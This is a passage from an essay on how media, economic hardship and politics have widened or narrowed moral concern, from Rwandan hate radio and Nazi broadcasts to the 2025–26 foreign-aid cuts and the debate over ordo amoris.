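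Editors also give disasters very unequal attention. A drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person, and a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Editors who choose stories this way act as if an African death counted one-fortieth as much as an Eastern European one, whatever they believe about human equality. Unequal coverage has outlasted the era of network television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) followed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage still favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

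Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2018) found that Israeli forces were more likely to attack Palestinians when a scheduled event was about to dominate the next day's American news. This pattern held only for attacks that risked killing civilians. If Israeli commanders chose the timing deliberately, they must have expected Americans who saw those deaths to object.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

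On 2 September 2015 a photographer found the body of Alan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy, face down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the pictures on social media. By then the war in Syria had killed about 250,000 people, and organisations had published the rising death toll for years with little public response. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier, so its records show how the photograph affected donations.

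| Week | Average donations per day, in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

There is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have raised donations 55-fold in a week. By the sixth week, donations were not statistically different from their earlier level, though refugees were still arriving in Sweden in large numbers. In late November the Swedish government announced that it would cut its asylum rules to the minimum European law allowed.

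Social media probably made the photograph of a drowned Syrian child spread faster, but humanitarian campaigns have used pictures of dead or suffering children for more than a century. *A horrific photo of a drowned Syrian child* (2016) traces this history and suggests that some of the pictures spread very widely long before the internet. If each one had permanently widened moral concern, even slightly, fewer such appeals should be needed by now.

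### Hate radio and a soap opera in Rwanda

In 1993 Hutu extremists in Rwanda founded the radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). It played popular music, called Tutsis cockroaches and, during the genocide of 1994, urged listeners to kill them. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in an almost random pattern. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this pattern to compare villages with good reception to similar villages with poor or no reception. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people the authorities later prosecuted, about 509,000 in all.

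Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, 12 to 13 per cent more people took part. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, a tenth of the total, to the station. Reception of another station that didn't call for killing made no difference, so the hilly terrain itself is unlikely to explain the result. He estimates that the broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in the villages that could hear them, and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators also suggest that the radio persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

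Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive a station didn't necessarily listen to it. In the typical locality, the signal covered only a tenth of the area. He also found that adding radio reception to the model didn't improve its predictions for localities left out of the calculation. Measuring listening badly would usually hide an effect instead of creating one, so the objection doesn't show that the broadcasts were harmless, but it does make a figure as exact as 51,000 hard to trust.

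The political scientist Scott Straus argues that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate can't disprove it. Every village he compared was in a country at war, under a government that wanted the killing. The broadcasts made it clear that nobody would punish killers or make them return what they stole, so some listeners may have joined in without hating Tutsis any more than before.

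Ten years later a Dutch organisation, LaBenevolencija, used radio in Rwanda for the opposite purpose. In its soap opera *New Dawn*, two fictional communities fall into violence over land and favouritism, and a boy and girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace. For *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck sorted 12 communities into pairs of similar communities and randomly assigned one in each pair to *New Dawn* and the other to a soap opera about health. Forty people in each community listened together every month for a year.

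*New Dawn* hardly changed what listeners believed. They were no more likely than the others to think that bystanders share responsibility for violence, or that marriage between groups brings peace. But they had a different idea of how people ought to behave. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of telling her children to marry within their own group would have had about a 40 per cent chance after a year of listening. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, the poor and political leaders.

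At the end Paluck gave each community a stereo and secretly recorded how its members decided to share it. The health groups mostly agreed to hand it to the local authority. The *New Dawn* groups argued, making seven dissenting proposals to the health groups' one. They also made seven remarks about the group's ability to cooperate, while the health groups made one. The study covered only twelve communities, and agreeing about a stereo is very different from protecting a neighbour. Still, the results suggest that a broadcast can change conduct by changing what people think others will accept, even if their private opinions stay the same.

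Like Yanagizawa-Drott, Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand (2019) used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills, but they studied the post-genocide government's broadcasts, which tell Rwandans that they are one people. Those with better reception attached less importance to ethnicity and trusted members of the other group more. The government also suppresses most open discussion of ethnicity, which may partly explain why the message works. But together the two studies make it hard to argue that radio itself favours either hatred or tolerance.

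### Hearing the other side

Wright thought television made it harder to picture foreigners as monsters, because viewers could see them close up. Some Croatian villagers near the border with Serbia could hear their former enemies at length on Serbian public radio. The broadcasts are meant for Serbs, but the signal reaches some Croatian villages and not others, and Croats understand the language. Many people who could receive it listened, apparently in part for singers they remembered from the old Yugoslavia.

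*Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) compared Croatian villages with and without reception of Serbian public radio. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties in 2007 and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the village centre. Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the Serbian broadcasts changed the votes of 3 to 4 per cent of those exposed to them. They also played recordings to 80 Croatian students. Serbian public radio made the students more hostile to Serbs, and a more neutral private Serbian station had the same effect to a lesser degree. Neither changed how they felt about Bosnians or Hungarians.

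The broadcasts weren't aimed at Croats, and listeners seem to have learned from them that many Serbs still disliked Croats. Accurate information about how other people talk among themselves can evidently reduce goodwill, at least when the talk is hostile.

The effects of radio can depend on who controls it, as they did in Germany. From 1929, the Weimar government broadcast political news and kept the Nazis off the air. Hitler took over the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared changes in the Nazi vote between places with better and worse reception.

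| Election | What the radio carried | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government news, no Nazis | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Five weeks of Nazi propaganda | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The later broadcasts had more uneven effects. In places with a history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues judged partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, better reception led to more deportations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In places without that history, it led to fewer of both. The researchers conclude that the broadcasts worked at least partly by persuading or repelling listeners, because propaganda that only signalled that attacks on Jews would go unpunished shouldn't have reduced such attacks anywhere.

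### The internet

The internet could widen concern only if people used it to look beyond their own country, and mostly they don't. In *Rewire* (2013), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman found that in the 30 countries he compared, domestic sites usually took well over 90 per cent of the traffic to leading news sites. Researchers at Facebook found in 2011 that 84 per cent of friendships on the site were between people in the same country. The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart (2009) argued that trade barriers, censorship, poverty and the values people learn in childhood limit the influence of foreign media, and that national cultures were not converging.

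Meanwhile, people have come to depend on many more strangers than they pay attention to. In 2008, bad mortgages in the United States helped bring down Iceland's banks, and British savers lost access to their deposits there, though few of those borrowers and savers had probably ever thought about each other.

Domestic media content can also narrow concern. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common on Facebook, attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily than in otherwise similar towns. The New York Times reported in *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* that an earlier version of the work covered 3,335 attacks over two years, and that attacks were about 50 per cent more frequent where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national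 average.

That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because heavy Facebook use may coincide with other things that make attacks more likely. The outages are better evidence, because the link between hostile posts and attacks disappeared during major Facebook and internet failures. In the 2019 version of the study, Müller and Schwarz also report that the link was weaker when other big stories distracted people, and that posts about other subjects didn't predict attacks. But an outage cuts off more than hostile posts, including the messages people use to arrange to meet, so the study shows more clearly that social media helped attacks spread than that it made Germans hate refugees.

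The pattern isn't universal. GDELT Project's *When Facebook Is the Internet* describes research in Myanmar, where most people reached the internet through Facebook and the platform had been used for a hate campaign. Areas with better mobile coverage had no more ethnic conflict than others, though there was suggestive evidence of a link during the crisis over the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority.

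In July 2019, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) paid randomly chosen users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate Facebook around the anniversary of the Srebrenica massacre, when arguments about the war are at their worst. Contrary to expectations, those who left ended up with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, according to CSMaP's *New Study in Bosnia and Herzegovina Finds Deactivation of Facebook Accounts Linked*. This happened mainly in places where nearly everyone belonged to the same group. Facebook may have been the main place where people there met people from other groups.

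Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the trial in Cyprus and found no overall effect, as they report in *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*. Among those who took part in 2021, though, the result again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were. A trial like this can only take individuals off Facebook while everyone around them stays on it. If the site has changed what a whole town considers normal to say, someone who leaves it for a few days still lives with that change.

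Newer experiments change what people see on social media instead of cutting off their access. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) altered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Moving posts hostile to the other party up or down the feed shifted users' feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users either to X's own selection of posts or to posts in chronological order. Those who switched to X's selection became more conservative in several views, including on the war in Ukraine. Switching from X's selection to chronological order had little effect, apparently because people went on following the accounts they had found. The effects in both studies are small, but a platform can change the feeds of hundreds of millions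 of people at once.

### Why exposure works both ways

The effect of media on moral concern depends largely on how they portray distant people. Viewers who gave money after the Kurdi photograph had seen a victim. RTLM told its listeners that Tutsis were about to seize power and that killing them was self-defence, as Buchanan and Powell's theory of threat would lead us to expect. Media can also show people simply as people with jobs and opinions. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) compared Indian villages that got cable television between 2001 and 2003 with villages that didn't. Many of the programmes featured city women who worked and spent their own money. After cable arrived, village women became less accepting of husbands beating their wives and less likely to prefer sons. These changes deepened concern for people already inside the moral circle.

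Audiences also notice what the people around them seem to think. *New Dawn* had its effect on people who listened in groups. But Paluck (2010) later ran a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which listeners in randomly chosen regions heard a soap opera followed by a talk show that encouraged them to discuss it. Compared with people who heard only the soap opera, they discussed it more but ended up less tolerant and less willing to help members of groups they disliked. Singer's theory suggests that discussion should favour the wider principle in the long run, but in a place with fresh grievances and no agreed principle to appeal to, a year of discussion seems to have reminded people of what they resented.

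Finally, sympathy lasts longer when people can act on it at once in a way that commits them, which is close to Haskell's point about the sugar boycott. The number of people signing up for monthly donations to the Swedish Red Cross rose from 106 in August 2015 to 1,061 in September, and nearly all of them were still giving in January 2016. By then one-off donations had long since fallen back, and most monthly donors had presumably stopped thinking about the photograph every day.

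## Cases in which concern contracted

Swedes who signed up for monthly donations kept giving partly because stopping required action. Legal protections similarly stay in force until someone removes them. But governments have removed protections from whole groups of people, and those reversals show how far anyone can count on wider moral concern to last.

### France restores slavery

The French decree of February 1794 abolishing slavery freed only some of the people it covered. Planters in Martinique had already turned to the British for protection, and colonists in Réunion and Mauritius refused to apply the decree. In Guadeloupe the governor, Victor Hugues, did free the enslaved, but then forced most of them to keep working on the plantations. He also recruited many of the men to drive out a British force.

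Emancipation had therefore been partly a weapon of war. When France and Britain made peace in March 1802, emancipation lost its military use, and French troopships could cross the Atlantic safely. In May the legislature voted by 211 to 63 to keep slavery where it had survived and to reopen the slave trade. In July Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe, where French troops had already landed. Louis Delgrès, a French officer born free in Martinique, led the resistance there. He addressed a proclamation "to the entire universe", and when the troops surrounded him, he blew himself up along with several hundred followers.

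This reversal fits badly with Buchanan and Powell's hypothesis that gains erode when harsh conditions return, because France in 1802 was at peace for the first time in ten years. Planters did spread fear through pamphlets that used the killing of whites in Saint-Domingue to argue that Africans were unfit for freedom. But Napoleon mainly wanted sugar revenue and control of the colonies. The case is closer to what Wright's theory predicts when a partner stops being useful.

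The institutions that might have protected the freed people were already gone. The constitution of 1795 had put the colonies under the same law as France, but Napoleon's constitution of 1799 put them under "special laws" instead. He closed most of the Paris newspapers in 1800 and removed leading critics from the legislature early in 1802. This case fits Singer's theory, which implies that moral concern usually shrinks after discussion is silenced. Slavery lasted another 46 years, until a revolution in Paris brought the abolitionist Victor Schœlcher into government. A decree in April 1848 freed about 250,000 people.

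### Louisiana takes back the vote

Congress gave Black men in the defeated Southern states the vote in 1867, and the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 banned states from denying it because of race. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. It had 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904, about 1 per cent of the 1896 number.

In 1898, Louisiana adopted a new constitution that restricted Black men's voting without mentioning race. To vote, a man now had to either prove that he could read and write or own property worth $300. The constitution exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana had gained the vote a few months after that date.

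Violence against Black Southerners came long before the laws that took away their vote. In 1873 a white militia killed dozens of Black men, many of them prisoners, at Colfax in Louisiana. Federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers, but the Supreme Court overturned the convictions in 1876, partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private individuals. Black men went on voting in large numbers for another twenty years, despite intimidation and fraud.

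As cotton prices collapsed in the 1890s, many poor white farmers joined the Populist Party, and in 1896 the Populists allied with the Republicans, whom most Black voters supported. Poverty had pushed some white farmers towards Black voters because they had a common enemy. The alliance made a serious bid for the governorship, but the ruling Democrats kept power with the help of widespread fraud. Feeling threatened, the Democrats then changed the voting rules, which removed tens of thousands of white voters as well as Black voters.

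Propaganda played a larger part in North Carolina, where a similar alliance had won power. In 1898 Democratic newspapers there ran months of stories and cartoons portraying Black men as rapists and tyrants. Two days after the November election, armed white men overthrew the elected government of Wilmington and burned the offices of the city's Black newspaper. The state adopted a literacy test for voting two years later.

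The North could have stopped this. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate dropped it. The Supreme Court accepted Mississippi's voting rules in 1898, and in 1903 it told Black citizens of Alabama that it could not help them. The Northern press was free and literate voters could read about what was happening, but most of them let it happen. That counts against Singer's expectation that open discussion favours the wider principle, at least over periods as long as a lifetime. Black Louisianans got effective protection only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The share of Black adults in the state who were registered to vote rose from about 32 per cent before the Act to about 59 per cent within three years.

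### Germany takes back citizenship

An 1869 law gave Jews equal rights in the North German Confederation, and the new German Empire extended it nationwide in 1871. Over the next sixty years Jews became judges and professors, and Walther Rathenau became foreign minister. About 100,000 Jews served in the German forces in the First World War, and some 12,000 died.

In April 1933, ten weeks after Hitler became chancellor, a new law dismissed most Jewish civil servants. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 reserved full citizenship for people "of German or related blood" and banned marriages between Jews and other Germans. The government issued more than 400 anti-Jewish laws and decrees before the war, and during the war it murdered about six million of Europe's Jews.

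Germany had nearly all the conditions that should widen moral concern according to theories of connection and reasoning. It was rich, almost every adult could read, and its scientists had won about a third of the Nobel Prizes in the sciences. It was also one of the world's three largest trading nations. Jews and other Germans were colleagues, neighbours and often relatives by marriage. German exports lost more than half their value between 1929 and 1932, so a defender of commerce can reply that trade was failing before moral concern did. But people who had worked alongside Jews for decades could recognise their humanity without foreign trade.

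Antisemitic propaganda achieved little for decades before the reversal. Antisemitic parties had contested elections since the 1880s, and after 1918 nationalists blamed Jews and socialists for Germany's defeat, yet the Nazis won only 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928. By July 1932 some six million people were out of work or about to be, and the party won 37 per cent. This is the best historical support for Buchanan and Powell, because the message was years old but won mass support only when life became harsh.

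But hardship can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of American workers were also unemployed in 1933, and the United States had elected Franklin Roosevelt. Not all Nazi voters were voting against Jews, either. The historian William Sheridan Allen, who studied a single German town, concluded that its people came to antisemitism through Nazism, rather than the other way round. Germany passed the Nuremberg Laws after unemployment had already fallen by more than half. By then the government could reward people for excluding Jews with the jobs and businesses that Jews had to give up.

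Germany's institutions failed quickly. President Hindenburg had governed by emergency decree since 1930, and a decree of February 1933 suspended civil liberties. In March the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it. The police had arrested or driven out the Communist members, and only the Social Democrats voted against the law. Judges, many of whom had served under the empire, applied the new laws. German Jews regained equal rights in 1945 because Germany lost the war, and by then most of them had fled or were dead.

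### The cuts in foreign aid

The contractions of the past two years are much milder, and they affect people who never had votes or citizenship in the countries that helped them. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official figures, reports that aid from its main donors fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest fall on record. Aid came to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of the donors' national income, down from 0.34 per cent the year before. American aid fell by 56.9 per cent after the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Germany, Britain, Japan and France also cut their aid.

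The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent this year. It projects that health aid will be between 29 and 46 per cent lower than in 2024, and that aid for malaria control may fall by up to 60 per cent. It attributes the cuts to tight budgets, rising defence spending and pressure to spend at home. Aid was also this low around 2000, at about 0.22 per cent of donors' income, after the Cold War had ended and poor countries had lost their value as allies. It then rose for two decades.

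The way donors distribute the remaining aid also suggests that they follow their own interests. Aid to Ukraine, including money from EU institutions, rose by 18.7 per cent in 2025 to $44.9 billion, which the OECD notes was more than its members gave directly to all the countries of sub-Saharan Africa combined. As Wright would point out, European governments have a much greater stake in Ukraine's survival than in Malawi's.

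Researchers have estimated deaths from the aid cuts in two ways. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute in Washington, divided the dollars cut by the cost of saving a life, which it put at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. American spending on health aid was about $3.1 billion lower in 2025 than in 2024, which at that rate implies about 900,000 deaths. Other researchers fitted statistical models to past aid and mortality in many countries, then projected the effect of cuts. One such study, *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, appeared in *The Lancet* in 2025. Another, *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (De Silva and colleagues, 2026), appeared in a sister journal and covers all donors.

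| Estimate | What it covers | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development | US cuts, measured by money spent in 2025 | 0.5 to 1 million in a year |
| Center for Global Development | US cuts, measured by new commitments | 0.67 to 1.6 million a year |
| *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* | End of USAID's programmes, to 2030 | more than 14 million |
| *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* | All donors, current trend, to 2030 | 9.4 million (6.2 to 12.6 million) |
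| *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* | All donors, severe cuts, to 2030 | 22.6 million (16.3 to 29.3 million) |

The projection of 14 million deaths is the least credible. Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) points out that the same study credits USAID with preventing nearly 92 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. If death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 levels, about 160 million more people would have died, so the study implies that one American agency caused well over half of the world's progress. The later study attributes to all donors together an effect only about 50% larger than the earlier one attributed to USAID alone. Reason goes too far in calling the method a correlation between two rising lines, since the study compared 133 countries that received different amounts of aid and adjusted for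 other influences. But aid may have gone to places that were improving for other reasons. The article accepts that aid saves lives and treats the lower estimates as serious attempts.

Those lower estimates assume that nobody replaces the lost money. Nigeria's legislature voted an extra $200 million for health, though American health aid to the country may have fallen by $500 million. The Center also warns that any such figure "remains guesswork" without data from the ground.

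Zambia has since provided some of that data. NPR's *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* (2026) describes how researchers led by Dean Karlan, formerly USAID's chief economist, compared the southern provinces, where USAID had run the American HIV programme, with the north, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run it. The freeze interrupted the northern clinics for a week or two and the southern ones for several months. Testing in the south fell by 22 per cent at first. Deaths among patients there began to climb about ten months after the freeze, and by April 2026 they were 26 per cent higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected, or 625 additional deaths. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that nobody had died because of the cuts. The Zambian figures make that very hard to maintain, though a count from part of one country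 can't confirm an estimate for the world.

Even before the cuts, American concern for foreigners was wide but extremely shallow. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life it saves at about $13 million. A government that pays this to save a citizen's life but won't pay $3,457 to save a foreigner's gives the foreigner less than a three-thousandth of the weight. The United States was already leaving many such lives unsaved before 2025, because aid had never reached everyone it could have helped.

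Public opinion may have changed much less than policy. In an early 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research group, respondents guessed on average that foreign aid takes about a quarter of the federal budget. Some 58 per cent thought the country spent too much on aid, but only 34 per cent did after learning that the share is about 1 per cent.

### Refugees

The United States cut its refugee ceiling from 125,000 in fiscal year 2025 to 7,500 in 2026, the Latin Times reports, and Reuters called the new ceiling the lowest on record. In May 2026 President Trump raised it to 17,500 and reserved the extra places for Afrikaners, white South Africans descended mainly from Dutch settlers. *Emergency Presidential Determination on Refugee Admissions for Fiscal Year 2026* (Federal Register, 2026) says that South Africa's government and party leaders had been inciting racial violence. South Africa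 denies that it persecutes Afrikaners. Refugee Council USA (2026), which campaigns for refugees, says that Afrikaners made up about 95 per cent of arrivals under the 2026 ceiling, and that the 2027 ceiling is again 17,500, mainly for them.

There are more than 41 million refugees in the world, so even the old ceiling admitted about three in every thousand. The new policy differs more in how it selects refugees than in how many it admits. When the administration suspended the programme, Afghans who had worked for the American forces and Rohingya who had fled massacres in Myanmar were waiting with approval or promises from the United States. Gratitude was reason enough to favour the Afghans, who would also count as partners under Wright's theory. The administration defended its choice by citing "grave humanitarian concerns" and the wrong of racial discrimination. It used the language of universal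 concern to justify favouring one ethnic group, which suggests that officials still expected the public to want a universal reason.

### The campaign against empathy

Some public figures now argue that people care too much about outsiders. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Vice President J. D. Vance, Elon Musk, the Baptist podcaster Allie Beth Stuckey, the Catholic bishop Robert Barron and the Canadian marketing professor Gad Saad have used phrases such as "toxic empathy" and "suicidal empathy" to justify restricting immigration, cutting social spending and sending troops to police cities. Saad's book *Suicidal Empathy* came out in May 2026 and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gad Saad, the doctor who diagnosed the West*, entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number one.

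Saad defines suicidal empathy as "the proactive will to be victimized for a supposed higher noble goal" (quoted in The Washington Times). Quillette's *Playing Gad* (2026) illustrates the idea with a woman who takes in a homeless man and then puts up with his abuse because she assumes something terrible must have happened to him. Saad thinks whole societies do this. According to his publisher's summary on NetGalley (*Suicidal Empathy*, 2026), politicians coddle violent criminals and treat self-defence as wrong. Musk has said he believes in caring about other people, but that a civilisation must not let such care destroy it.

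There is a reasonable argument for limiting empathy. People sympathize with whoever is in view, and a judge who sees a defendant weeping in court does not see the person the defendant may attack next. The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar but nonpolitical case in *Against Empathy* (2016). A state also has duties to its own citizens that it doesn't have to everyone, and it can't admit everyone who would benefit from moving there. Even a hostile review, The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics*, accepts that empathy can do harm when people take it too far.

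The campaigners' most serious example is the sexual abuse of girls by groups of men, many of Pakistani descent, in English towns such as Rotherham. Alexis Jay's official inquiry estimated in 2014 that at least 1,400 children had been abused in Rotherham over sixteen years, and reported that some council staff had been nervous about mentioning the abusers' ethnicity for fear of being thought racist. That nervousness did terrible harm, but the staff were afraid for their reputations, which is different from empathizing with the abusers. Jay also found that police had treated many of the victims with contempt. The girls, mostly poor and often in care, had received too little concern.

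The argument fits foreign aid even less well. A Zambian who takes HIV pills does not harm Americans, and global health programmes cost the United States about $10 billion a year, roughly a seventh of 1 per cent of federal spending. Bloom wanted to replace empathy with reasoned compassion, which would favour cheap treatment for distant strangers. Defenders of the cuts need other grounds, such as waste, dependence on donors, or the view that taxes belong to the taxpayers' own country. Nigeria's health minister partly agreed about dependence, saying that responsibility for his citizens' health care "ultimately rests on us."

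A bestseller doesn't show how many people have changed their minds. The campaign may matter more for changing which views seem respectable, as the soap opera *New Dawn* did in the opposite direction in Rwanda. If politicians no longer suffer politically for appearing indifferent to foreigners, they can cut protections that most voters would mildly prefer to keep.

### Do gains act as a ratchet?

Some people compare moral concern to a ratchet, meaning that once a group has gained standing, it can't lose it, or at least that losing it is much harder than gaining it was. The strict version is false, as the cases of Louisiana and Germany show. The weaker version deserves more attention, because protections have tended to return.

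| Group | Gained protection | Lost it | Regained it | Years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Protestants | 1598 | 1685 | 1787 | 102 |
| Enslaved people in Guadeloupe | 1794 | 1802 | 1848 | 46 |
| Black voters in Louisiana | 1867 | 1898 | 1965 | 67 |
| German Jews | 1871 | 1935 | 1945 | 10 |

Slavery had existed for thousands of years before France first abolished it, but France abolished it again only 46 years after restoring it. Perhaps people can restore a protection faster than they can invent it, because they have a text to cite and a memory of how it worked. The lawyers who fought for Black voters in the 1940s and 1960s relied on the Fifteenth Amendment, which no state had been able to repeal. Each time, the group lost its protection, but the public claim that it was entitled to protection survived.

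The table makes the theory look stronger than it is, however, because it includes only groups that regained protection. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492 and did not formally revoke the order until 1968. The groups in the table regained protection through a revolution in Paris, a federal government willing to overrule Louisiana, and the military defeat of Nazi Germany, rather than through gradual changes in opinion. Nothing in the history of German opinion suggests that Jews would have regained their rights by 1945 if Germany had won the war.

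The worldwide legal ban on slavery is the best candidate for an irreversible gain in moral concern. No recognised state has restored legal slavery since 1980. When Islamic State openly revived slavery in 2014, selling thousands of Yazidi women and girls in Iraq and Syria, most other jihadists did not follow, and it had lost its territory by 2019. But governments have practised slavery under other names. Nazi Germany brought more than twelve million foreigners to work in the Reich, most of them by force, about eighty years after Russia abolished serfdom. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, including 3.9 million whom states compelled to work. That was about 3.5 people in every thousand, whereas Hochschild counts three-quarters of humanity as living in bondage in the 1780s. But the total was more than twice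 the number of people whom slave ships took from Africa in three and a half centuries.

A ban on slavery is also easier to keep than an aid budget. To restore slavery, a government would have to pass a law and defend it publicly against the people it meant to enslave and against every other state. To end an aid programme or shut out refugees, it can simply not renew the annual funding or admissions ceiling, and the people harmed can't vote in its elections. This difference predicts quite well which gains have lasted. It doesn't explain Louisiana, where Black men made up more than two-fifths of registered voters in 1896 but lost the vote anyway because their opponents controlled the counting.

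Even a small risk of reversal matters over long periods. If a protected group has a 5 per cent chance of losing its protection in each generation, it has about a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of keeping it for eight generations. Nobody can yet tell whether the risk for the ban on slavery is 5 per cent or close to zero, because the ban has covered the whole world for only 46 years. German Jews had legal equality for 64 years before they lost it.

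## Whether a wider circle is a better one

Calling it a reversal when German Jews lost their citizenship assumes that their having it was a gain, which hardly anyone disputes. But many defenders of the recent cuts in aid and refugee admissions deny that those cuts are a reversal. They say governments had come to care about people in the wrong order, and that putting citizens first corrects the mistake.

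### The order of love

In late January 2025, J. D. Vance told Fox News that an American leader's compassion belongs first to fellow citizens. He called it a very Christian idea that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and after that "you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world." In a longer quotation on the University of Notre Dame's blog Contending Modernities, he added that this doesn't mean hating people outside your borders. Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called the idea less Christian than "pagan tribal". Vance told him to google *ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", and asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to a distant stranger as to his own children.

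Very few people think strangers should come before family. Singer wants parents to look after their own children first, though for impartial reasons. Vance also said that much of the far left had inverted the order, but according to *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Americans of every ideology give those closest to them the most concern. People disagree about how much less a stranger should count, and whether a government's duty to its citizens is like a parent's duty to a child.

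Vance's "after that" could mean two things. A government might give a foreigner's needs a tenth of the weight of a citizen's, in which case it would still help the foreigner first if her need were more than ten times as great. Or it might meet every citizen's needs before any foreigner's, however great, so that a child dying abroad would have to wait until every case of hay fever at home had been treated.

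Christian tradition doesn't support a strict ranking. The theologian Stephen Pope (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, finds two tests in Augustine, the fifth-century bishop from whom the idea comes: how closely someone is connected to you and how much help they need. Augustine thought Christians should wish everyone well equally but, since they can't help everyone, should take special care of the people whom place, time or opportunity has brought close to them, almost by chance. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, said a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if the father's need is less urgent. He thought no general rule could settle how to balance connection against need.

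Pope Francis answered Vance, without naming him, in the Vatican's *Letter of the Holy Father* (2025) to the American bishops. He accepted that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration, but condemned the mass deportations. Christian love, he wrote, is "not a concentric expansion of interests that little by little extend" to others. Winfield (2025), in *Pope Francis rebukes Trump administration migrant crackdown, taking direct aim at Vance*, took this as a correction of Vance, but Francis was equally rejecting the picture that Hierocles and Lecky drew. He thought people become fully themselves only through a relationship with everyone, especially the poorest, so concern for all humanity can't come last.

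That is hard to reconcile with Augustine, who compared love to a fire that seizes what is nearby before it spreads. But an article in the Catholic Herald (2026) argues that Francis can't have meant to deny that love has an order, since we can't love everyone in the same way, and that fraternity means wishing everyone the same good. If so, Francis and Augustine both ask for equal goodwill and accept that help will be unequal.

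Both sides appealed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man whom a priest and a Levite have passed by. James Orr defended Vance in *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris*, published in First Things, pointing out that the Greek word for "neighbour" comes from a word meaning "near". He concluded that we must care for people "within the compass of our practical concern", whatever divides us from them, but not for every victim everywhere. Stephen Pope objects that Orr doesn't explain how to tell who falls within that compass. Technology also changes who does. A traveller on the road to Jericho could help only the people he came across, but anyone with a bank card can now pay for a stranger's HIV pills in a minute. Haskell argued that people feel responsible for suffering once they have an easy way to relieve it. If Orr means practical reach, connectivity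 has been enlarging our duties for centuries. If he means kinship or citizenship, the Samaritan is a poor example, because he shared neither with the man he helped.

Vance has since given a better argument. In his memoir *Communion*, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), he writes that a Christian politician has to preserve the social cohesion that makes generosity possible, and that large-scale immigration weakens it. This defends partiality by its results, so evidence could support or refute it. But it is an argument about immigration, and foreign aid, such as sending mosquito nets to Malawi, seems unlikely to weaken social cohesion in Ohio.

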